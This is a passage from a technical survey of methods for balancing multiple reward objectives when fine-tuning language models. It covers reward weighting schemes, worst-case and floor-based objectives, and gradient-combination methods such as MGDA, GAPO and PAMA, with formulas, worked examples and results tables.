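| GRPO | 8.3 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 834 |
| GDPO | 22.2 | 70.9 | 42.6 | 487 |
| SAW | 25.6 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 28.3 | 77.0 | 49.9 | 856 |

SA-MRPO was the only training method that raised the average score above the original model's, but its AIME score fell by more than 20 points. Part of the gain on MATH-500 probably comes from the test's 4,096-token limit, which cuts off long answers. Liu and colleagues measured 93.6% on MATH for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model before training, when it could use 32,000 tokens. SA-MRPO led SAW by only 2.5 points, and results varied by about two points between training runs.

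Reducing the weight of a satisfied objective doesn't stop performance on it from getting worse. In another set of maths experiments, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but produced more overlong answers in 10. The rule also sets weights as if every objective could reach its maximum score, so one with a lower ceiling keeps some weight after the model has learned everything it can.

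### Learning the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that some Pareto fronts contain points that no fixed set of weights can reach. For example, if three models score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two objectives, all three are on the front, but the middle one never has the highest weighted sum. When the weights add up to 1, its sum is always 0.4, while at least one of the others has a sum of 0.5 or more.

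One of their methods keeps the developers' weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the Pareto front found so far. It is the same for every objective, so it changes the size of an update but not the balance between objectives. In standard GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels it. In the GRPO runs, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 with one set of weights and fell from 0.832 to 0.825 with another. These differences look like chance.

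Their other method changes the weights themselves. If $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, each step applies

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\Big(\alpha\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\Big)$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1, with $\alpha$ setting the speed of change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

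With GRPO, this method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy, at 0.836, and did better on conciseness and clarity. Its answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with 831 to 861 for fixed weights, and its clarity score was 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.96. The shorter answers are surprising because the weight on conciseness had fallen. These figures are averages over the best checkpoints of each run, so they don't show how well the final model balanced the objectives.

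The benefit depends on the model. Lu and colleagues saw only limited gains with Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. When Lu and Jiang later applied the method to the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for equal fixed weights.

### Different weights for different prompts

A medical question may call for more caution than a request for a poem, so the best weights can depend on the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to read a prompt and predict its weights. For training data, they take answers that people preferred, score them with each reward model and turn the scores into target weights:

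$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. With $\tau = 1$, an answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gives target weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A preferred answer's scores are meant to indicate which qualities matter for that prompt.

A high score may instead mean that the quality was easy to achieve, or that the reward model uses a higher scale. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score would not change that model's preferences, but it would reverse the weights in the example. The rule also gives the most weight to whatever already scores highest, which is nearly the opposite of what SA-MRPO does. The weights may not measure what matters to users, but the method's reported gains on summarisation, question answering and maths suggest that they can still be useful.

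### Raising a weight when an objective stops gaining

Lu and Jiang use their covariance law to decide when an objective needs help. Their method, COVER, starts with equal weights and tracks the covariance between each reward and the answers' advantages, after clipping. If $\bar{c}_m$ is the running average for objective $m$ and $c_m^*$ is a target that developers choose, each step applies

$$\lambda_m \leftarrow \lambda_m \exp\big(\eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)\big),$$

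where $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast the weight can rise. Above the target, the weight stays the same. COVER never lowers a weight, although an objective's share of the total shrinks when other weights rise. It needs no separate gradient for each objective, so it adds almost no compute.

The results below compare the final scores with those from equal fixed weights. The MATH-500 figures are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs.

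| Dataset | Main objective | Fixed weights | COVER | Conciseness, fixed weights | Conciseness, COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Accuracy | 0.358 | 0.435 | 0.959 | 0.859 |
| MBPP | Pass rate | 0.424 | 0.475 | 0.864 | 0.720 |
| XSum | Coverage | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 0.848 | 0.830 | 0.884 | 0.932 |

On MATH-500, COVER hardly changed peak accuracy. Most of the gain came from a smaller drop after the peak, 0.101 instead of 0.149. On MBPP, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but the model still ended below its starting score. Both improvements came with a loss of conciseness.

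COVER did not prevent coverage from collapsing in the XSum summaries. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, when COVER had raised the weight on coverage only from 33% to 35% of the total. By the time that share reached 68%, the model was writing summaries of about four tokens and producing few longer ones to reward.

The best MATH-500 result came with a covariance target of 0.40, far above the usual range of 0.05 to 0.16. The covariance never reached this target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, from 33% to 74% of the total. COVER therefore acted more like a schedule for increasing that weight than a response to problems during training. Targets within the usual range had no clear effect.

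A larger fixed weight might therefore work as well. Lu and Jiang tested this on IFEval by fixing the weights at COVER's averages. Instruction following scored 0.676 with these weights and 0.714 with COVER, which suggests that the timing matters. However, helpfulness was higher with the fixed weights, at 0.764 against 0.729. The weights in that test also stayed close to equal, so it doesn't show whether a fixed weight would work as well on MATH-500, where the shift was large.

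A low covariance can also mean that an objective has no room to improve. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness started and ended at 0.999, yet COVER raised its weight at every step, to 71% of the total. This did not visibly hurt performance there, but in other cases it could take weight away from an objective that still needs to improve. SA-MRPO would have reduced the weight on harmlessness to almost zero.

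The best target also varies with the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the drop in accuracy over the first 210 steps was 0.357 with fixed weights and 0.493 with a target of 0.40, which had worked best for the smaller model. A target of 0.10 reduced the drop to 0.187 and was the only target that reliably reduced it while keeping final accuracy above that of fixed weights.

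## Protecting the weakest objective or task

Most of the methods discussed so far maximise a weighted sum, so gains on some objectives can offset losses on others. Other methods include protection in the goal, either by maximising the score on the worst objective or by setting minimum scores for some objectives.

### Replacing the sum with a minimum

The max-min problem has an equivalent form with weights:

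$$\max_\theta \min_{z}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k J_k(\theta), \qquad z_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k z_k = 1.$$

For any given model, the weighted sum of scores is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest score. Training can alternate between improving the model under the current weights and shifting weight toward the lowest score. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied this idea, as group DRO, to training data divided into groups. It also warns that a good worst-group result on training data may not carry over to test data.

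The Tchebycheff score is a close relative that lets developers set weights. It measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value $r_k^*$, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest:

$$T = \max_k\; \lambda_k\,(r_k^* - r_k).$$

Training minimises $T$. In the earlier example of three models scoring (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), no weighted sum favoured the middle one. With an ideal of (1, 1) and weights of 0.5, $T$ is 0.3 for the middle model and 0.5 for the other two, so minimising $T$ favours the middle one. *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) states the general result that, with a suitable ideal point, each point on the Pareto front can be reached with some set of weights. However, nobody knows in advance which weights lead to which point.

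Only the worst objective affects $T$, which makes training awkward. As *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) points out, the gradient jumps whenever two objectives tie for worst. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$T_\mu = \mu \log \sum_k \exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda_k\,(r_k^* - r_k)}{\mu}\Big).$$

Now every objective contributes to the gradient, and those with larger weighted shortfalls have more influence. If two objectives each have a weight of 0.5 and their shortfalls are 0.6 and 0.2, the one with the larger shortfall gets 88% of the influence at $\mu = 0.1$ and 55% at $\mu = 1$. According to *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026), a very small $\mu$ gives the hard worst-case score and a very large $\mu$ gives the ordinary weighted sum, so developers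 can set $\mu$ to get any balance between the two.

When several objectives score the same answer, the result also depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over answers. Suppose model A scores (1, 0) on half its answers and (0, 1) on the other half, while model B scores (0.4, 0.4) on every answer. If the scores are averaged first, A has the higher minimum, 0.5 against 0.4, even though each of its answers fails completely on one objective. If the minimum is taken for each answer first, A averages 0 and B averages 0.4. Separate tasks don't have this problem, because each answer has only one score.

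### Setting floors for the other objectives

MOPO, the method from *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that sets a floor for every objective except the main one, gives each floor a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$. For fixed multipliers, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[p_1(y) + \sum_{k \ge 2} \lambda_k\, p_k(y)\Big]\Big),$$

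where $p_k(y)$ is the chance that a judge prefers answer $y$ to a comparison answer on objective $k$. A multiplier rises while its objective is below the floor and falls, at most to zero, while it is above. MOPO then trains the language model to imitate answers in the dataset, giving more weight to those that the formula makes more likely.

The formula has the same form as the RLHF solution with a weighted sum. Because the optimisation problem is concave, a weighted sum with the right weights would in theory give the same policy. MOPO's advantage is that developers can state what performance they will accept, and training finds the weights.

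In practice, developers don't know which floors are achievable, so MOPO periodically resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. That version also becomes the new reference model. The resets keep the floors realistic but weaken the protection, because each one allows a further loss. If the fraction were 0.9, five resets would let an objective fall to 59% of its original value.

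The smallest model tested was phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters. The results below are normalised rewards averaged over five runs, with the main objective first. PARM is a rival method that takes the desired weights as an input, and MODPO is the weighted version of DPO described earlier.

| Objectives | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
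| Humour, harmlessness | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.36 |
| Avoiding hallucination, faithfulness | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.39 |
| Human preference, faithfulness | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.45 |

MOPO beat MODPO on both objectives in all four pairs. Its scores were all within one standard deviation of PARM's, and PARM scored higher on faithfulness in both summarisation tests.

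With three objectives and a 7-billion-parameter model, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23 on the same objectives. The paper calls MOPO's result the most balanced. MOPO does have the higher average, but its lowest score is the same as PARM's, and PARM's three scores are closer together.

In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a thesis with an earlier account of MOPO, Agnihotri (2025) warns that methods that use multipliers often enforce constraints weakly or oscillate. When MOPO had to keep answers within a range of lengths, the average length stayed in range, but many individual answers could still have fallen outside it.

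### Choosing training pairs by their weaker score

Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, apply the minimum to each answer. They leave the DPO loss unchanged and alter only how they choose the preference pairs. They tested the method on emotional support conversations and on price negotiations, with one score for practical progress and one for warmth. For each turn in a conversation, the procedure is:

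1. Sample eight replies from the reference model, using temporary instructions that push some toward the task and others toward rapport.
2. Have a fixed judge, Llama 3.1 8B, score each reply from 0 to 1 on both objectives.
3. Rank the replies by the lower of their two scores, breaking ties by the sum.
4. Use the top reply as the winner and the bottom one as the loser, but discard the pair if their lower scores differ by less than 0.25.

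Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for progress and 0.3 for warmth, and another scores 0.55 and 0.6. The sum favours the first reply, 1.20 to 1.15. The minimum favours the second, 0.55 to 0.30, and the difference is just large enough to keep the pair. Tu and colleagues treat these rules as two members of a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise a low score:

| Rule | Reply (0.9, 0.3) | Reply (0.55, 0.6) | Winner |
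|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.575 | First |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.57 | Second |
| Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 0.57 | Second |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.55 | Second |

The geometric mean is enough to reverse the ranking in this example, and unlike the minimum, it also increases when the stronger score improves. Tu and colleagues tested only the minimum.

For emotional support, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned first, then trained further and tested on 406 turns from 30 new conversations. The lower of the progress and warmth scores on each turn rose from an average of 0.37 to 0.64. Average progress rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and average warmth from 0.47 to 0.71, and the average gap between the two fell from 0.26 to 0.16. For negotiation, Gemma 3 27B was trained without being fine-tuned first. Over 103 turns, the lower score rose from 0.583 to 0.657, and the gap fell from 0.177 to 0.135.

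The same judge chose the training pairs and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. It also rated the human negotiators' turns far below both models' turns, at 0.275 for progress and 0.466 for warmth. The human turns came from different contexts, but such low scores are a reason to check the results with a second judge or human ratings.

A more basic gap is that Tu and colleagues report no model trained on pairs chosen by the sum of the scores. They compare their model only with the model before DPO and with human turns, although they had stored every candidate's scores and could have built the other pairs without running the judge again. The reply their rule rejects may have balanced scores, since a reply scoring (0.2, 0.2) would lose to both replies in the table. Much of the training may therefore teach the model to prefer good replies to bad ones, which selection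 by the sum would also do. The large rise in both scores fits that explanation as well as theirs.

The benefit also depends on the starting model. In full ten-turn support conversations with a simulated user, the weaker score averaged 0.292 for the trained model and 0.147 for the fine-tuned model it started from. But the original Llama model, before any fine-tuning, scored higher, at 0.315. The trained model was well ahead of the original Llama model on the first turn but had lost its lead by the fifth. In negotiation, the trained model's lead over its starting model shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that their method helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is.

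### Giving more training to the worst task

For separate tasks, Ramesh and colleagues developed Multi-Task GRPO, which turns their limit of $\varepsilon$ on the gap between any two tasks into a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \min_z\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k J_k(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big| z_k - \frac{1}{K} \Big|.$$

The extra term penalizes unequal weights, so weight shifts to the worst task only from tasks that lead it by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the worst task receives all the weight.

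Real training changes the weights gradually, but they can still collapse onto one task. Each weight comes from a number $\xi_k$ through the softmax function, $z_k = e^{\xi_k} / \sum_j e^{\xi_j}$, and each step applies

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \alpha\, z_k\,(J_k - \bar{J}),$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the weighted average reward and $\alpha$ sets the speed. As long as one task has the lowest reward, its $\xi_k$ rises at every step. Its weight soon approaches 1 and stays there until another task becomes the worst. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' runs, Countdown, the arithmetic game, received almost no weight after the early steps.

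Their remedy is to replace the reward $J_k$ in this update with

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $I_k$ is the improvement in the task's GRPO objective after the latest update. A task now gains weight if its reward is low, if it has stopped improving, or both. Suppose one task has a reward of 0.3 and is improving by 0.10 per step, while another is stuck at 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.2$, their signals are 0.16 and 0.12, so the stuck task gains weight even though its reward is higher. With $\lambda = 1.2$, the signals are 0.46 and 0.72, and the weight goes to the task with the lower reward.

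The weights may not be reflected in the gradient if many of a task's prompts give no gradient. The sampler therefore first sets a target number of useful prompts for each task. Suppose a task should supply 16 of the 32 prompts in a batch, but 75% of its prompts give no gradient. Finding 16 useful ones takes about 64 attempts, so the sampler multiplies the task's share of the attempts by $1/(1-0.75) = 4$. It tracks the percentage of prompts that give no gradient during training, caps the multiplier at 5, and draws again for tasks that are still short of their target.

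Ramesh and colleagues first trained the 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on three tasks of medium difficulty: Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, where the model must infer a rule from three examples. They also tested the weights and the sampler separately.

| Training | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with changing weights | 41.9% | 43.9% |
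| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

Changing the weights without the sampler improved the worst task but lowered average accuracy by eight points. In that setup, ARC supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts, short of its average target weight of about 0.80. The sampler with equal weights did better than DAPO on both the worst task and average accuracy.

Using both parts raised worst-task accuracy to 58.8%. DAPO, which discards prompts without a gradient, already achieved most of the improvement over GRPO. Adding the changing weights to the sampler contributed 4.2 points, which could be due to chance with 200 test questions per task. The gain in speed is clearer. Each step took about 10% longer than with DAPO, but a run with $\lambda = 0.2$ reached 50% on the worst task after 38.6 hours, compared with 98.0 hours for DAPO.

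The next experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of the same three kinds of puzzle. With $\lambda = 1.2$, worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO, but average accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose. Small values of $\lambda$ favoured the hard tasks in general, because those improve slowly, and left accuracy on the easy tasks lower than under DAPO.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained on the three kinds of puzzle one after another, in two of the six possible orders, with both GRPO and DAPO. The best of these four runs reached 41.1% on its worst task, compared with 46.3% for their method. Ordinary mixed training with DAPO scored about 40%, so mixing alone doesn't explain the advantage.

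The largest gain came with Qwen2.5-7B, trained on competition maths, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions. Accuracy on the worst task, ARC, was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with Multi-Task GRPO at $\lambda = 0.2$. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.05 reduced worst-task accuracy to 33.1% but raised the average.

The improvement signal may not always be necessary. Ramesh and colleagues tried a simpler rule that uses only rewards and pulls the weights slightly back toward equality at each step. On three tasks, it matched the full method's worst-task accuracy and had a higher average. It did less well on nine tasks, where the pull strength that had worked for three tasks left the worst task below DAPO's result. All these tasks have answers that a program can check, so it is unclear how the method would work with a reward model's scores.

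### When the weakest objective is hopeless or noisy

Giving the most weight to the worst score makes sense only if more training can raise it. If one task can never get above 40% while the others could reach 90%, a worst-case rule will keep prioritizing the first task long after its score has stopped improving. Noise also wastes training, because an objective may have the lowest measured score only by chance in the latest batch.

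Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, observed both problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its own answers to imitate three specialist models, one each for maths, coding and instruction following. Each domain's loss measures how far the model is from that domain's specialist. Under ordinary group DRO, the worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps. On 54% of the steps without a spike, the gap between the worst domain and the next worst was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. A brief burst in the coding loss raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, where it stayed until the end of training, although coding was no longer the worst domain. When they used the raw losses, coding eventually received the entire budget because its loss was naturally larger.

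The method limits the effect of any single spike and shifts the weights substantially only when differences exceed the noise. It also defines the worst domain as the one whose loss has risen furthest above its own best level. Suppose the loss for instruction following falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and then climbs back to 0.6, while the coding loss falls only from 1.0 to 0.9. A rule based on current loss would favour coding, whose loss is higher, but this method favours instruction following because its loss has risen 0.2 from its best level. The resulting model ranked first on most of six benchmarks.

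This definition keeps a domain that can't improve from absorbing the budget, because such a domain has no gains to lose. For the same reason, it gives no extra help to a domain that is stuck for lack of training. Multi-Task GRPO instead gives a task more weight both for having a low reward and for not improving. This helps a neglected task, but it wastes training on a task that can't improve. A smaller $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because a task still gains weight for not improving. The caps on the sampler limit only the number of attempts to find useful prompts.

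*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by regrouping maths prompts during training according to how often the model solves them. Its weights multiply the advantages instead of changing how many prompts the model sees. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, the advantages are zero, so even a large weight on that prompt has no effect. On three Qwen3 base models, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with GRPO. Those gains are averages over benchmarks, so they show more efficient training rather than better balance.

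Methods that balance several scores on one answer have their own safeguards. MOPO sets floors that an earlier version of the model has already exceeded, so that a multiplier doesn't keep growing to enforce a floor the model can't reach. It also compares each floor with a pessimistic estimate of performance. This reduces the risk that noise hides a violation, but it can give an uncertain objective more weight than it needs.

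In MINT, the 0.25 margin removes many pairs whose ranking could be due to noise in the judge's scores. It can also remove useful pairs when no reply scores well on one objective. If every reply scores 0.1 for warmth, a reply that scores 0.9 for progress and one that scores 0.3 have the same minimum score. The method then discards the pair, so the model learns nothing about progress from that turn.

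Developers can't tell from a flat score alone whether a task has been neglected or wouldn't improve with more weight in the training mixture. A short training run on that task alone would help. If the score rises, the task can still benefit from more weight. If it stays flat, developers have reason to suspect a low ceiling, a faulty reward or too few correct answers to learn from, and extra weight would probably not fix any of these.

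## Combining the gradients of the objectives

Methods that protect the weakest objective usually set their weights from scores, but another group sets them from gradients. At each training step, the gradient-based methods search for a change to the parameters that improves every objective. If every step did so, no objective would get worse, and developers would not have to choose weights or floors.

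### A step that helps every objective

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of its two objectives are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. A small step of size $\eta$ in direction $d$ changes objective $k$ by about $\eta\, g_k \cdot d$, so the objective increases if the dot product is positive and decreases if it is negative.

Suppose the two gradients are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. Their average is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which has dot products of −0.5 with $g_1$ and 1.5 with $g_2$, so a small step along it makes the first objective worse. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give $(0.1, 0.3)$, whose dot product with each gradient is 0.1, so both objectives improve. When the weights sum to 1, both objectives improve only if the first has a weight between about 0.67 and 0.71, and this range changes with the gradients.

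The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, finds suitable weights by looking for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{c}\; \Big\| \sum_k c_k\, g_k \Big\|^2, \qquad c_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k c_k = 1.$$

In the example, the squared length is $10c_1^2 - 14c_1 + 5$, which is smallest at $c_1 = 0.7$. The shortest average works because every objective with a positive weight gains at the same rate, and any objective with zero weight gains at least as fast. If one gradient had a smaller dot product with the average than the rest, shifting some weight to that gradient would make the average shorter, so it could not have been the shortest.

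The same problem can be written as $\max_{\|d\| \le 1} \min_k\, g_k \cdot d$, which applies the max-min rule to the gain from a single step instead of to the scores.

MGDA protects the first objective but reduces the total gain. For steps of equal length, its two gains add up to 45% of the total from the plain average. Training also stops once the shortest average has length zero, because no small step then improves every objective. A model at this point is called Pareto stationary. Every model on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary if the scores change smoothly with the parameters, but training can also stop at a Pareto stationary model far from the front.

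MGDA's guarantee applies to small steps computed from exact gradients. In practice, training uses gradients estimated from a batch of examples. The combined gradient also usually goes through the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update separately and so changes the direction MGDA computed.

### Why MGDA can stall on a satisfied objective

MGDA gives the most weight to short gradients, and an objective that is close to its best value usually has a short gradient. Suppose the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.05)$, so the objectives don't conflict. The shortest weighted average puts 99.75% of the weight on the second objective. The first then gains 0.0025 per unit of step size, compared with 0.5 under equal weights. If the second gradient shrinks to zero, that objective gets all the weight and training stops, although the first could still improve without making the second worse.

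Vári-Kakas and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two losses that share an optimum. The first is the squared distance to that point. The second is zero everywhere on a circle through the point and rises steeply on either side of the circle. With equal weights, training reached the shared optimum in 1,201 steps. MGDA got stuck elsewhere on the circle, where the second loss is already zero.

This weakness matters most for models that are already good at some objectives, as when Lu and Jiang measured near-perfect harmlessness before training. They also combined MGDA with GRPO, computing a separate clipped gradient for each objective, to compare the combination with a plain weighted sum.

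Even when training doesn't stall, equal gains may be the wrong target. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that when one objective is nearly optimal and another is far behind, equal progress holds back the weaker one.

### Rescaling the gradients

The GAPO method divides each gradient by a power of its own length, $\|g_k\|^p$, before finding the shortest average. Each objective with a positive weight then gains in proportion to $\|g_k\|^p$. With $p = 1$, all the gradients have length 1, so a short one no longer dominates. In the example with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.05)$, the first objective gains 0.5 again.

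With two objectives and $p = 1$, the shortest average is always the midpoint of the two rescaled gradients. GAPO is then equivalent to rescaling the gradients to equal length and weighting them equally.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The results are for prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Training | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Harmless answers |
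|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO with $p = 1$ beat MGDA on both objectives, by a larger margin on harmlessness. MGDA did not stall, probably because both objectives had plenty of room to improve. The same reward models were used for training and testing, but GPT-4o also preferred GAPO's answers to the starting model's on both objectives.

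Two features of GAPO weaken its theoretical support. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the weights from the last layer's gradients only, so the guarantee that all objectives improve together doesn't cover the rest of the model. GAPO also assumes that the model has a lot left to learn on objectives with large gradients. Wu and colleagues' measurements on separate tasks contradict this, since the tasks with the largest gradients had some of the smallest gains.

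A variant called P-GAPO lets developers set the weights on the rescaled gradients. It did better than a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO doesn't search for the shortest average of the gradients, so its steps can worsen performance on an objective.

### Using advantages instead of gradients

A separate gradient for each objective takes extra memory and computation. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this with PAMA, a method that works on advantages.

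For one sampled answer, the gradients of all the objectives lie along the same line, because each is the gradient of the answer's log-probability multiplied by that objective's advantage. PAMA first replaces negative advantages with zero. The solution to the minimum-norm problem is then to use the smallest advantage. The gradient is multiplied by 0.3 for an answer with advantages of 1.2 and 0.3, and by zero for an answer with advantages of 1.2 and −0.4.

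PAMA therefore reinforces only answers that are better than expected on every objective, which is stricter than MGDA. Suppose one answer has advantages of 2 and −0.5, and another has −0.5 and 2. Making both answers more likely would improve both objectives on average, but PAMA reinforces neither. PAMA can also stall, as MGDA does. If all answers do equally well on one objective, that objective's advantages are close to zero, and so is the minimum.

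On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, PAMA raised both rewards above those from a weighted sum. The sentiment reward for film reviews was 2.32, compared with 1.62, and the length reward was 1.42, compared with 1.23. The result for Llama 2 7B was less balanced:

| Method | Harmlessness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| Approximate MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

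He and Maghsudi write that PAMA optimised both rewards effectively, but its length reward was the lowest of the three. These figures come from a single run. The version of MGDA in the comparison also set its weights from advantages, so the experiment doesn't test PAMA against MGDA with real gradients.

Researchers have used gradient-based methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although He and Maghsudi call these methods infeasible for large models. Their reason is that comparing the gradients of ten objectives would take about $10^{12}$ operations for a model with ten billion parameters. But a model of this size needs about that many operations just to process a hundred tokens. Computing and storing the gradients is more demanding, but still manageable for a few objectives.

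### Keeping the developers' weights

MGDA has no setting for how much each objective matters. RACO, the method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, starts from the gradient $g_0$ that the developers' weights $w_k$ would give and then corrects it:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\, \frac{\sum_k \tilde{p}_k\, g_k}{\big\|\sum_k \tilde{p}_k\, g_k\big\|}, \qquad \tilde{p}_k = \min(p_k, w_k).$$

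The correction weights $p_k$ favour whichever objective would otherwise do worst, and $c$, a number between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. Without the minimum, this is the older method of conflict-averse gradient descent. Chen and colleagues added the minimum because the correction sometimes overrode the developers' priorities. Suppose the developers' weights are 0.2 and 0.8, but the correction weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Taking the smaller weight for each objective gives 0.2 and 0.1, so the first objective's correction weight falls from nine times the second's to twice the second's.

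RACO reduces harm to individual objectives but does not rule it out. For the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 1)$, with equal weights and $c = 0.4$, the first objective changes by −0.22 instead of −0.5. It would stop getting worse only if $c$ were at least 0.71. Chen and colleagues prove that training with RACO converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted loss stops at such points too, so RACO can change which of them training reaches but not which points count as solutions.

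The main test of RACO was training models to write summaries that are both good and short. In 60% of the summary pairs, the longer one was better, so the objectives often conflicted. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO and two rival methods all improved quality on Llama 3.1 8B, but only RACO also improved conciseness. These scores measure how strongly the model prefers the right summary in existing pairs, so they may not reflect the summaries it writes. In a second experiment, reward models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness, and RACO again had the better trade-offs.

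The results on safety were less consistent. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two rivals on four models. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO's win rates ranged from 47% to 71% and exceeded 50% in five of the eight comparisons. The best value of $c$ also varied between models, from 0.4 to 0.8, so developers have to tune it for each one.

### Removing the part that conflicts

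Gradient surgery, a method from multi-task learning, changes the gradients themselves. When two gradients have a negative dot product, it removes from each one the part that points against the other:

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j.$$

For the two gradients above, $g_1$ becomes $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $g_2$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The update is their sum, $(0.2, 1.4)$, which improves the first objective by 0.2 and the second by 1.0. With two objectives, a small enough step along the sum can't harm either one. With three or more, removing one conflict can bring back another.

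Cai and colleagues apply this rule to each module of the network separately, such as a single attention or feed-forward block. Suppose the dot product of two tasks' gradients is +3 in one block and −1 in the other. The total is +2, so ordinary surgery, which uses the gradient of the whole model, would change nothing. Modular surgery would resolve the conflict in the second block. If the total were negative, ordinary surgery would also change the gradients in blocks where the tasks agree.

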